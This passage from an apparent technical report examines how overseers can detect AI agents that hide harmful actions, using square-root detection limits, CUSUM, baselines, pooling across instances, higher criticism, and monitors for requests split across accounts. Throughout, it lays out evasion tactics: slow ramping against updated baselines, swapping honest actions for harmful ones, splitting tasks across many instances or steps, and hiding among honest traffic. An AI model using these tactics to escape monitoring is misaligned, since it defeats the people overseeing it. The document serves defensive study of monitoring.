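|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 3,000 | 330 | 300 |
| 1,000 hours | 30,000 | 2,580 | 949 |
| 10,000 hours | 300,000 | 25,080 | 3,000 |

An agent that adds exactly 300 actions in 100 hours, regardless of other activity in the account, still sets off the alarm half the time, so the last column is not a sharp boundary.

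This square root law comes from research on hidden messages. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a radio sender who hides a weak signal in background noise while a warden listens. It assumes that the warden knows the statistics of both the noise and the signal and uses the best possible test. In n uses of the channel, the sender can reliably send an amount of information proportional to √n while the warden does hardly better than guessing. If the sender attempts more, then as n grows, either the warden is almost certain to notice or the receiver cannot read the message reliably.

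The evidence in each observation grows with the square of the signal's strength, so the evidence from n observations grows with n times the strength squared. To keep this total constant as n increases, the sender has to reduce the strength in proportion to 1/√n. The sum of the n signals then grows in proportion to √n. The same reasoning applies to an agent's extra actions per hour.

The computer scientist Andrew Ker and his colleagues had found a similar law for steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary files such as pictures. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) states that a picture with four times as many elements can hide a message only twice as long at the same risk of detection. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) notes that a uniform picture can hide much less than one with a lot of texture. Similarly,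 an agent can hide twice as much activity in an account whose hourly counts vary twice as much.

The square root law does not hold in every model. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking it "with a pinch of salt", since under some assumptions the hidden total grows in proportion to n. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a survey, describes the extreme case, in which a sender who knew exactly how ordinary pictures vary could produce messages that vary the same way, and nobody could detect them by observing the pictures.

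An agent can do the equivalent by replacing honest actions with harmful ones instead of adding to them. If it replaces 5 of 100 honest requests with harmful ones, the total is still 100, so no test of the total can detect the change. Overseers need a count that harmful actions change, such as the number of requests for records that the task does not require.

The law also assumes that the overseers know when to start adding up the actions. If the agent starts after 10,000 honest hours and adds 5 actions an hour, its excess is at first small compared with the random variation in the long record, and the total test takes about 620 more hours to reach its threshold. CUSUM would still take about 29, because its sum restarts at zero whenever the account looks normal. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (2014) shows that a radio sender also benefits when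 the warden does not know when to listen.

### Wrong and shifting baselines

These calculations assume an average of 100, but overseers have to estimate it. Suppose the true average of an honest account is 101. After 900 hours, its total is likely to be about 900 above the expected total. The test's threshold at that point, 30√900, is also 900, so the test has an even chance of flagging a harmless account, and that chance grows with more data. CUSUM is less affected because an error of 1 is smaller than its allowance of 2.5, but its average time to a false alarm still falls from 738 hours to 264.

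Busy hours also tend to follow one another. If half of each hour's deviation carried over to the next, the standard deviation of a total over many hours would be about 1.7 times as large as if the hours were independent. To keep the same false alarm rate, the overseers would have to raise the threshold by the same factor, which would let the agent do more without triggering an alarm.

Honest work also changes over time, so many systems keep updating their baseline from recent activity. An agent can exploit this by increasing its activity gradually. Suppose the overseers reset the baseline every month to the previous month's average, and the agent adds 1 more harmful action an hour each month. After a year it takes 12 harmful actions an hour, or 8,640 a month, but it is never more than 1 above the baseline. A CUSUM against this moving baseline would fire about every eleven days instead of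 once a month, and a busy team might attribute the extra alarms to chance. If the overseers had also kept the original baseline, a CUSUM against it would fire within about nine hours.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this weakness in detectors that learn normal behaviour from data. An attacker who can influence the training data can poison it so that the detector later misses the real attack. They tested several poisoning methods and developed a defence. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds on how much poisoning can achieve against a detector that flags whatever lies too far from the centre of its training data.

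Keeping an old baseline next to the current one is a simple precaution, but a company whose business grows by 12% in a year would get the same alarm as the company with the agent. Somebody then has to find out why activity rose before accepting the new level as normal. This takes much less time than reviewing hourly alarms, because it comes up only a few times a year.

### Sequential tests on AI agents

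Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models and agents, mostly to catch mistakes and declining quality rather than deliberate evasion. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a detector that runs CUSUM on how surprising an agent's behaviour is, with separate sums for several kinds of signal, and raises an alarm while the agent is still working. A second language model examines the case only when there is reason to, because each check requires a call to that model. The paper acknowledges that probes of a model's internal activity have reportedly predicted failures considerably earlier than is possible from its observable behaviour.

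The hourly counts in the example followed a known bell curve, but an agent's scores rarely do. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) is part of a line of work that avoids this assumption by treating detection as a bet. The overseers start with an imaginary stake and bet that the next observation will look unusual, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that their stake ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%, however the data are distributed. A large gain is therefore strong evidence of a change, and researchers have built versions of CUSUM on such bets. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to the programs that check agents' work.

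Baselines are a particular problem for these detectors. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a change can come from the users' requests, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools or its safety rules. What an agent does next also depends on what it has already done, so it is more useful to compare its behavior with what one would expect after that history. A fixed baseline may not suit agents that learn or drift. Once a detector has found a real change, overseers may have to recalibrate their other checks.

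*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to detect gradual change in long conversations with language models. The scores began to fall from the first turn of every conversation, including the normal ones, so there was no stable period to use as a baseline. Even in a version without this general decline, detectors developed on one model did not transfer to two others. CUSUM found 6 of 18 changed conversations on one of these and 1 of 18 on the other. A simple threshold on a different score found 11 and 16, but it also flagged 6 and 3 of 12 unchanged conversations.

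Timing made things worse because the detector needed 40 turns before it could raise any alarm, and the change began at turn 34. The numbers are small, and these models were not trying to hide anything. Still, a detector with memory needs time to establish what is normal, and many agent sessions end before it has. Overseers could compare a new session with earlier ones, provided that the tasks really are similar.

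### Storage, privacy and rare acts

CUSUM stores one running sum per account, plus the average and standard deviation, which takes much less space than a sliding window. The sum can also outlast the logs, so an organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days could still notice a slow excess that began earlier.

Other sequential tests need more memory. The threshold random walk, for example, has to store which machines each source has already contacted. Jung and colleagues point out that an attacker could fill this memory with traffic from many forged addresses and then scan unnoticed.

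An alarm without records is also hard to use. If CUSUM fires after 29 hours, the reviewers know that activity has been too high but not which actions were harmful. To find out, they need detailed logs, which reveal a lot about the people the agents work for if kept for a long time, such as whose files they opened and whom they wrote to. One compromise is to keep the sums for a long time and the detailed logs only briefly, but to keep the logs longer for an account whose sum is rising.

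Some harm takes only one action. An agent that deletes the only backup of a database adds one action to a count that varies by 10 anyway. Counting rare types of action separately helps somewhat. If an account normally changes access permissions once a week, three changes in one day would happen by chance about once in six years, but they would not stand out in a total of 2,400 daily actions. Separate counts work only if the harm takes several steps, though. When one action is enough, the detector has no evidence until the damage is done, so only a gate can prevent the action.

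## Dividing activity among many instances

The longer an agent takes, the more likely it is to be discovered. An agent that can run many copies of itself avoids most of this delay and added risk. If the limit applies to each instance separately, N instances have N times the allowance, so the bound rises from L × T/W to N × L × T/W.

Suppose a harmful task takes 10,000 actions, and each instance takes only 10 an hour because more would stand out.

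| Instances | Time to finish the task | Actions per hour, all instances together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours (about 42 days) | 10 |
| 10 | 100 hours (about 4 days) | 100 |
| 100 | 10 hours | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 10,000 |

With 1,000 instances, each log shows only ten actions in an hour, yet the whole task is over within that hour.

Splitting a task among many instances also lowers the chance of discovery, if that chance depends on elapsed time. In the earlier calculation, where half of all intruders are discovered within 14 days, only 13% of those who need 42 days would last that long, while almost all of those who need an hour would. Splitting doesn't lower the chance of discovery through random checks of sessions. Reviewers who read one in every 1,000 session-hours have about a 63% chance of opening at least one of the harmful hours, whether one instance works for 1,000 hours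 or 1,000 instances work for one hour each. But they can stop a slow task partway through, while a one-hour task will usually be finished before they read about it.

A thousand instances rarely work a thousand times as fast as one. Some steps have to wait for others, and a new instance doesn't have the others' findings unless it receives them. An outsider also needs a separate account or hijacked computer for each instance. An organisation's own agent may need much less if its overseers let it start sub-agents.

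Overseers can stop agents from getting past a gate this way by giving all instances one shared allowance. If the fleet may make 100 payments an hour, adding instances does not raise that limit. However, one busy or faulty instance can use up the whole allowance, and every server has to check the same count before it lets an action through. A shared allowance works well for actions that honest agents seldom need, such as changing permissions. But honest agents read files all the time, so a shared allowance for reading would have to be very large, and overseers need detectors as well.

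### Adding up the counts

Pooling counts across instances can reveal small excesses that many of them share. Suppose 100 instances each average 100 actions an hour with a standard deviation of 10, as in the earlier examples, and each adds 2 harmful actions an hour. Each instance's average rises by only 0.2 standard deviations, and an alarm set at 130 would take over two weeks on average to fire on any given instance.

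The 100 counts add up to 10,000 on average. If the instances vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 10 × √100 = 100, as it was for one account's total over 100 hours. The harmful actions add 200, which is 2 standard deviations. In general, an excess of 0.2 standard deviations in each of N instances becomes an excess of 0.2 × √N standard deviations in the total.

This total looks like that of a single account whose activity is 2 standard deviations above normal. An alarm set at 3 standard deviations would take about 6 hours on average to fire, and CUSUM would take about 5. By then the agents would have taken between 1,000 and 1,300 harmful actions.

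### Honest activity that moves together

The activity of honest instances is not quite independent. They are all busier on Monday morning, and they all retry their requests at once when a shared database fails. Even a very weak correlation of this kind matters in a large pool.

Suppose the correlation between any two instances is 0.01. Nobody would notice this by comparing two of them, because one instance's activity accounts for only 0.01% of the variation in the other's. But 100 instances form 9,900 ordered pairs, and each pair adds 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1 to the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the total. The variance rises from 10,000 to 19,900, and the standard deviation from 100 to 141, so the 200 harmful actions put the total only 1.4 standard deviations above the average.

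The effect grows with the size of the pool. The table shows how many extra actions an hour the instances can add together before their combined count triggers a three-sigma alarm, assuming honest activity is at its average.

| Instances | Separate alarms at 130 | One alarm on the total, independent instances | One alarm on the total, correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 300 | 423 |
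| 10,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 | about 30,100 |

For 10,000 instances, pooling is still ten times as strict as separate alarms, but it would be a hundred times as strict without the correlation. Adding more instances eventually stops making the pooled alarm stricter. If every instance adds 2 actions, the total at this correlation gets no more than 2 standard deviations above its average, however many instances are in the pool.

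Overseers can remove part of the shared variation by predicting it, for example from the time of day or the number of tasks that people have assigned. They could also compare each instance with the average of all the others in the same hour. This works if only a few instances misbehave, but if all of them do, the average rises too and the comparison doesn't detect the misbehavior.

### Hiding among honest instances

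The calculation so far assumes that the overseers pooled the right 100 instances. Suppose the 100 are part of a fleet of 10,000 and nobody knows which they are. The standard deviation of the fleet's total is 10 × √10,000 = 1,000, even if the instances' activity is uncorrelated. The 200 extra actions are now only 0.2 standard deviations, so pooling the whole fleet detects them no better than watching a single one of the 100.

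CUSUM would take about 117 hours on average to detect an excess this small. At 200 actions an hour, the agents would finish their 10,000-action task in 50 hours, well before the average detection time.

Smaller pools help only if they match the way the agent divided the work. If all 100 instances belong to one customer, a total for each customer brings the excess back to 2 standard deviations. If the overseers divide the fleet into 100 groups at random, each group contains about one of the agent's instances, and the excess in each is only 0.02 standard deviations. Testing 100 totals instead of one also produces more false alarms. Pooling therefore depends on linkage, the evidence that certain instances act together.

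### A few small deviations among many

Even when overseers can't link instances to one another, they can still check whether the fleet contains more unusual instances than chance would produce. The statistician John Tukey illustrated the idea for his students in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey called this second look "higher criticism".

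Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed it into a test for a few small deviations among many streams of data. One of their examples is the early detection of a biological attack, when a few districts report slightly more cases of a symptom than usual but none yet has an alarming number. Tukey had looked only at the 5% level. Donoho and Jin's test tries many levels and keeps the most striking result:

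HC = the largest value, over all levels α up to a chosen maximum, of √n × (share of streams significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Here n is the number of streams. The formula measures how far the number of unusual streams exceeds the expected number, in standard deviations.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 instances each add 20 actions an hour, or 2 standard deviations. The fleet's total is then 2 standard deviations too high, which is suggestive but could easily be chance. Counting the instances above various cut-offs gives clearer evidence:

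| Cut-off | Instances above it, honest fleet | Instances above it, with the 100 | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1,587 | 1,655 | 1.9 |
| 120 | 228 | 275 | 3.2 |
| 130 | 13.5 | 29.2 | 4.3 |
| 140 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 4.0 |

These are averages. The best of the four cut-offs gives 4.3, whereas the maximum in an honest fleet of this size should be about 2.1, according to Donoho and Jin's formula for large samples. They advise ignoring the most extreme cut-offs, where one or two chance events can dominate the result. For example, two honest instances above 140 would be enough to produce a value of 3, and that happens in about 4% of hours.

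The test shows that something is wrong but not which instances are responsible. Of the 29 instances above the cut-off of 130, about 16 are responsible and 13 are just busy. The other 84 responsible instances are below the cut-off. Donoho and Jin point out that one can sometimes detect that some streams deviate without being able to tell which.

The excess can also be too small for any test. Donoho and Jin, building on results by the mathematician Yuri Ingster, describe where this happens. They write the number of deviating streams as n^(1−β) and the size of each deviation as √(2r log n), in standard deviations. For very large n, detection is possible only if

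- r > β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4, or
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1.

Higher criticism succeeds wherever these conditions hold, even though it does not need to know how many streams deviate or by how much. Where r is below the boundary, all methods fail. For 10,000 instances and one hour of data, the boundary is roughly here:

| Guilty instances | Extra actions per hour each can hide | Total hidden per hour |
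|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 |
| 3 | 28 | 84 |
| 10 | 21 | 215 |
| 30 | 16 | 466 |

An agent that divides its work among more instances has to do less in each to stay hidden, but it can hide more in total. If up to about 10 instances in 10,000 are doing the hidden work, an alarm on the single busiest instance works as well as higher criticism in theory. Between 10 and 100, higher criticism works better. With many more than 100, the extra activity starts to be detectable in the total across all instances.

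These formulas are only reliable for enormous fleets. For 100 guilty instances in 10,000, they put the boundary at zero, which implies that any excess could be detected. But if each of the 100 adds 2 actions, a standard bound shows that for any test of a single hour, the false alarm rate and the rate of missed cases add up to at least 0.9, when tossing a coin would give 1. Donoho and Jin's own figures show that the theory becomes accurate only slowly as the number of streams grows. With a million streams, of which 1,000 deviate by about 1.2 standard deviations, the expected value of their test statistic at the theoretically best cut-off is 1.64, less than the 2.29 that is typical of its maximum when nothing is wrong. In a similar case with ten billion streams, the expected value is still slightly below the typical maximum.

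More time helps if the same instances keep misbehaving. After 100 hours, an instance that adds 2 harmful actions an hour is 2 standard deviations above its expected total, so the first of these tables applies again. But by then the 100 instances have taken 20,000 harmful actions, and many agent sessions don't last 100 hours. The test also assumes that honest streams are independent. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) cites later versions for correlated data, but overseers would first have to estimate the correlations.

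### Password guessing from thousands of computers

Attackers have divided their work in this way for many years, particularly to guess passwords for SSH, the standard program for logging in to a distant computer. Many administrators use software that bans an address after several failed logins. Haugsness (2008), in *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing*, described a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. The addresses took turns working through a list of usernames that began at "aaa" and never made more than 20 attempts in an hour between them, so the banning software had little to detect.

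In *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned*, Hansteen (2013) followed a network of hijacked computers that kept breaking into Linux machines for several years by dividing the attempts among its members. On his decoy servers, 4,158 computers made 44,513 attempts over 78 days, an average of about 11 each.

Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, looked for such attacks in login records from 2005 to 2012 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American research centre with about 4,000 employees and visitors. The records cover 12.9 million login attempts, of which 5.4 million used passwords. They first removed the 7,476 attackers that a simple counter catches, defined as computers that failed 20 times on one server within an hour without ever succeeding.

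For the rest, they ignored who was logging in and counted how many of every 100 password logins across the whole laboratory failed. They used groups of 100 logins instead of a fixed period because two failures out of four in a quiet hour are much weaker evidence of an attack than 25 out of 50 in a busy one, although the failure rate is the same. Normally about 7 in 100 failed, with a standard deviation of 4.24. They ran CUSUM on this count and tuned it to detect 10 additional failures per 100. At the laboratory's rate of about 500 logins a day, they expected two false alarms a year, and expected to detect an attack of this size after about a day, when the attacker would have made about 50 guesses.

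The standard deviation of 4.24 shows that correlation is a real problem. If every login independently had a 7% chance of failing, the standard deviation would be 2.55. Javed and Paxson attribute the difference to some people mistyping more than others, and to people who have forgotten a password failing several times in a row. A correlation of just under 0.02 between logins would produce the same spread. This wider spread means that 10 additional failures amount to 2.4 standard deviations instead of 3.9.

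The detector and follow-up analysis identified 99 periods of attack, nine of which were false alarms. Javed and Paxson grouped the other 90 into 35 campaigns involving more than 9,000 computers. On average, each computer made about two attempts per hour on each server, far below the limit of 20. One campaign in autumn 2009 used 1,734 computers against five of the laboratory's machines. In another, 88 computers tried six usernames that all existed at the laboratory, and none of these computers appeared in the records of four other sites, so the attackers had probably chosen the laboratory deliberately. Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory had apparently not noticed one of them.

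A simpler change, counting each computer's failures across the whole laboratory instead of on each server separately, would have caught many of the 35, because most of the attacking computers tried many different servers. Javed and Paxson name three campaigns, including the two just described, that neither count could have found. Pooling the attackers' failures was essential only for catching the most careful ones.

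Javed and Paxson had no independent list of attacks to check their detector against, so nobody knows how many it missed. They estimate that an attacker could average up to 45 guesses a day without detection. They identified the computers involved in each attack, partly by hand, from the servers and usernames those computers targeted in common. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr instead look for signs that computers run the same attack software.

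### Cash deposits

American law counters the splitting of cash transactions partly by requiring banks to add them together. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, which gives people with something to hide a reason to make smaller deposits. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a federal regulation, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. This includes transactions at all its branches in the country. If a bank knows that one person deposited $4,000 in cash at each of three branches in one day, it must treat the deposits as a single $12,000 transaction.

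A bank's duty to add up a customer's transactions depends on what the bank knows, so it matters who sees the records. A money transfer company described to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office, a customer who took a total of more than $10,000 in cash to two of the company's agents on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. Similarly, a counter on a shared platform could detect a total across AI instances that a counter inside each instance would miss.

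This pooling covers only transactions made at one bank within one business day. A separate statute, govinfo's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to divide transactions to avoid the report, whether at one bank or several, and over any length of time. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another law or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The money need not come from crime. According to the Department of Justice, prosecutors only have to prove that the purpose was to evade the report.

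Overseers of AI agents could apply the same principle and treat deliberate splitting as a reason to stop an agent, even before they know what the work was for. An instruction to keep each instance below its limit would be good evidence of deliberate splitting, but low counts across many instances would not be enough, because legitimate programs also divide large jobs this way to finish sooner. Punishment may deter a person who directs the agents, but it is unclear what would deter an agent that pursues a goal of its own.

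The government also adjusts the threshold to the risk. The National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) reports that certain businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 2027. FinCEN also encourages them to report customers who seem to be splitting payments to stay below the new limit, so it evidently expects splitting to continue at the lower level. For banks in general, the threshold may rise. Congress' *STREAMLINE Act*, which is not yet law, would raise it from $10,000 to $30,000, and Hill's *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the administration was moving to relax reporting requirements.

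### When no count rises

In all these cases the participants divide the volume of a single repeated action, such as guessing a password, paying in cash or copying a record. A pooled count can still find the excess if it combines the right activity. An agent can also divide a task by function, so that different instances carry out different steps.

Suppose a company uses agents for its accounts. One instance registers a supplier that does not exist, a second enters an invoice from that supplier, and a third approves the payment. Each instance has taken one action of a kind it takes every day, so its count is normal. The total for the fleet is also normal, and a higher criticism test finds nothing because no instance deviates. Lower thresholds and longer windows would not help either.

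Companies have long protected themselves against fraud by dividing the steps of a transaction among different employees, who would have to conspire to commit it. That protection is weaker if the steps are given to copies of one model that are directed by the same person or share a goal.

To detect division of function, overseers have to look at how actions fit together, but they can't check every combination, since a fleet of 10,000 instances contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. It is more practical to track what the instances act on. The supplier's record would show that it was a day old, that no person had ever dealt with the firm, and that agents had handled every step. A gate on the final payment could look for this kind of history and require a person's approval when it finds one. The check adds little work if new suppliers are rare, but somebody has to anticipate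 the combination, and agents can combine ordinary steps in many ways that nobody has listed.

This kind of division is easier to detect when it is repeated. One false supplier barely changes any count, but a thousand would sharply raise the number of new suppliers. Counts pooled across instances therefore limit how often such a scheme can run, though preventing the first payment requires a check on the instances' combined actions.

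## Telling which instances act together

Pooling reveals a small excess only if the overseers combine data from the instances that are acting together. Who runs these instances mostly determines how hard they are to find.

A company that runs all the instances itself can record the connections between them as they arise. It issues each instance's credentials, so it can label the instance with its task and the person who ordered the work, and pass both labels on to every sub-agent. It can then apply a single limit to the combined activity of all the instances on a task. The labels don't reveal cooperation between agents on different tasks, but the company can also look for this in their messages and shared files if the agents communicate through its systems.

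A company that sells access to a model has less information about which instances act together. It sees accounts, each with an email address, a means of payment and some network addresses. One person may own several accounts or share one with other people. If an agent leaves its operator's systems and signs up for an outside service, it appears there only as a new customer.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a spying campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets and divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

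### Many requests from one account

The easiest case for a service is a user who sends every request from the same account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They divided dangerous questions into smaller, ordinary-looking ones, did the same with questions that models normally answer, and trained a classifier to score the pieces. Given one piece of each kind, the classifier scored the one from the dangerous question higher 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

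The service can do better by considering many of a user's requests together. A rolling window gives a classifier only the most recent requests (fewer than 100 in this study) because the classifier can process only a limited amount of text. This worked well when about half of a user's requests were harmful, but it failed when harmful requests were rare, because newer harmless ones pushed them out of the window.

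The researchers' alternative was a buffer that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old they are. A language model reads them together and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful.

Suppose 20 of a user's 400 requests were harmful. The last 100 would include about five harmful requests, or 5%. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width and match the classifier's 76% accuracy, the buffer of 30 requests would include about six harmful ones, or 20%. That share is four times as high, but most of the requests in the buffer are still harmless.

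The researchers tested the buffer on simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. The share of correct comparisons rose only from 76% to 79% with the same small classifier, but from 71% for single requests to 86% for users with a larger model. False alarms still increased considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of the total. The simulated users were random samples of requests, so the test doesn't show how the buffer would treat a real scientist who asks about one sensitive subject for months.

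A monitor that sees a whole conversation may still not recognise the right moment to intervene. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures this with about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In some, the user has divided a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. Others contain a prompt injection, a malicious instruction that reaches the agent through a tool, for example in an email it reads.

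The benchmark gives a monitor credit only if its first alarm falls within a "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits at message 25 to sending an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would come too late.

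Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Monitors that judged the agent's actions told harmful transcripts from harmless ones in 95% of comparisons for divided tasks and 99% for prompt injection. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation did so in only 52% of comparisons for prompt injection. In divided tasks, however, every monitor did poorly at raising its first alarm within the harm window. The benchmark also allows false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, far more than a large service could review. It scores each transcript separately, so it doesn't test whether a monitor can connect several accounts.

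### Grouping accounts by what they ask

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor for tasks that someone has divided among accounts. It groups requests by content, whoever sent them:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. A second program converts the text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The monitor compares these numbers with the average of each existing group and adds the request to the closest one, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
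4. If the request is suspicious in itself, or its group has collected enough suspicious material from other sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

Comparing a request with a few group averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The last step is slow, but so few requests reach it that about 99% of traffic is hardly delayed.

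The researchers hid simulated attacks on computer security exercises among ordinary conversations and compared their monitor with one that sees a single conversation at a time:

| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Honest conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Grouped by content | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
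| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Grouped by content | 66% | 1.5% |

Grouping helped in both settings, but both monitors did worse with more honest traffic. In a real service, attacks would probably be rarer than one conversation in a hundred. A monitor that interrupted 1.5% of honest conversations would interrupt about 15,000 a day in a service with a million of them. The researchers counted a campaign as caught when the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, but one refusal might not be enough to stop a campaign.

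Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring groups, so Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to consult several groups at once. Grouping also caught people who tried to get the model to ignore its safety rules, because they reused versions of the same text in different sessions. But the researchers say someone who works hard to disguise the tasks can still partly complete them.

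### The same record with two explanations

The content of several requests can show that they would be dangerous together, but not whether anyone is combining the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines two terms to explain this. A "linkable group" is a set of requests that seem to come from one user, based on the service's account rules and technical data. An "access coalition" is whoever can collect a set of answers in one place. A person with twenty accounts may be one coalition with many linkable groups, while a family sharing a subscription may be several coalitions within one group.

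Suppose one account asks for code that lists the files in a folder, another for code that encrypts a file, and a third for code that displays a message on the screen. These requests might come from three students doing their homework or from one person assembling ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. That person would combine the answers outside the service, so if the words, accounts and times are the same, the service's record is identical in both cases.

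A program that decides from that record alone must therefore treat the students and the criminal alike. The service could also calculate suspicion scores, draft the answers before releasing them or examine the model's internal activity, but the results would be the same in both cases.

The service can still refuse requests, and Sun and colleagues calculate what that costs honest users. To be sure of stopping a divided task, it has to refuse every request for at least one of the necessary pieces, including those from honest users. It does least damage by choosing the piece that the fewest honest users want. If D is the sum of these smallest numbers over all the tasks it protects against, and it is willing to refuse B honest requests, then even the best possible policy leaves attackers a success rate of

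1 − B/D

on the task it protects least well. This assumes that each attacker tries once, that the tasks have no pieces in common, and that nothing in the record distinguishes attackers from honest users.

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark of 91 harmful programming tasks, split into 365 pieces, and 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces. D is 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean refusing 17.5% of the benign requests. They allow a defence to refuse at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. At the 1% limit, B is about 114, and the attacker's success rate is still 94%.

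A service can do much better if honest users return through accounts it recognises. Suppose all honest requests for a piece come from one familiar group, while attackers use new accounts. The service can then refuse the first request from any unfamiliar account, which stops every attacker who tries only once while refusing only about 0.8% of honest requests. In sampled cases between these extremes, honest users were only partly recognisable. With the 1% cap, attackers succeeded in 80% of attempts in the middle case and in 36% to 91% of attempts in most of the others.

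Retries remove much of this advantage. If a gate refuses nine out of ten such requests at random, a sender who tries five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one through. Each reply also gives the sender some information about what passes, while the service gets no feedback on whether its refusal was right.

When attackers could try again, none of the ten policies that Sun and colleagues tested reliably stopped them while staying within both caps. One policy had the unrealistic advantage of exact information about which piece each request supplied. When it pooled requests across all accounts, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of the honest requests for the same pieces. When it kept a separate tally for each account, it refused no honest requests, but attackers who used new accounts always succeeded. A reference program that was given information about who combined the answers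 stopped every attack and refused nobody else.

The tests included an adapted version of Brown and colleagues' grouping monitor, which refused nothing when tuned to stay within the caps. One likely reason for the difference from their results is that they hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web tasks, whereas the honest users in the newer benchmark wanted the same pieces as the attackers.

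Real services probably fall between the two, depending on how common the pieces are. In Sun and colleagues' tests, one defence within the caps stopped about 60% of first attempts when there was one honest request for each of the attackers' requests, but none stopped even 1% when there were more than eleven. The tasks are synthetic, and public data doesn't show how often honest people ask for such pieces or who shares the answers, so the benchmark can't show how often a real service would face the difficult case.

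### Shared traits

The limit on what a record can reveal applies when accounts leave no useful clue about who controls them. Accounts often do leave such clues, because running many by hand is a lot of work and people automate it.

Cequence, which sells software for detecting automated traffic, found one such clue on a telecom company's website. According to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, a new stream of visits appeared the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal AI agent. Within three weeks, the stream grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts, and their software identified itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

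When the browser's maker then released a new version, the telecom company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but in this stream its share rose from almost nothing to about 98% in roughly 48 hours. Thousands of unrelated people were unlikely to update that quickly, so one operator was probably updating a fleet of browsers it managed, which no individual visit could have shown.

Cequence classified over 270,000 of the transactions as automated but harmless, and the traffic was allowed to continue under monitoring. The agents were linked to a common operator, but they were apparently carrying out tasks for many customers. In Sun and colleagues' terms, they were one linkable group with many access coalitions.

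In another case, Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a consumer brand in 31 days. About 2.9 million of them (82%) scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection, which judges how much a visitor resembles a program. Cequence attributes the result to its analysis of behaviour over a session. For example, it treats visitors as abusive if they only ever open the sign-in page and fail every login, whatever name they use. Cequence sells this kind of analysis, and the article doesn't report how many legitimate logins were blocked.

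A company that serves many websites can find connections that no single site could. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* describes a day when the web infrastructure company saw 6.3 million requests from programs that posed as well-known AI bots and searched for passwords and other private files. About 1,600 network addresses sent 94% of these requests. Nearly all of this traffic came from one cloud provider. The addresses shared a list of 96 file names, and most of them rotated through the same dozen false names. The campaign reached more than 100,000 sites, so an average site received fewer than 60 of its requests that day.

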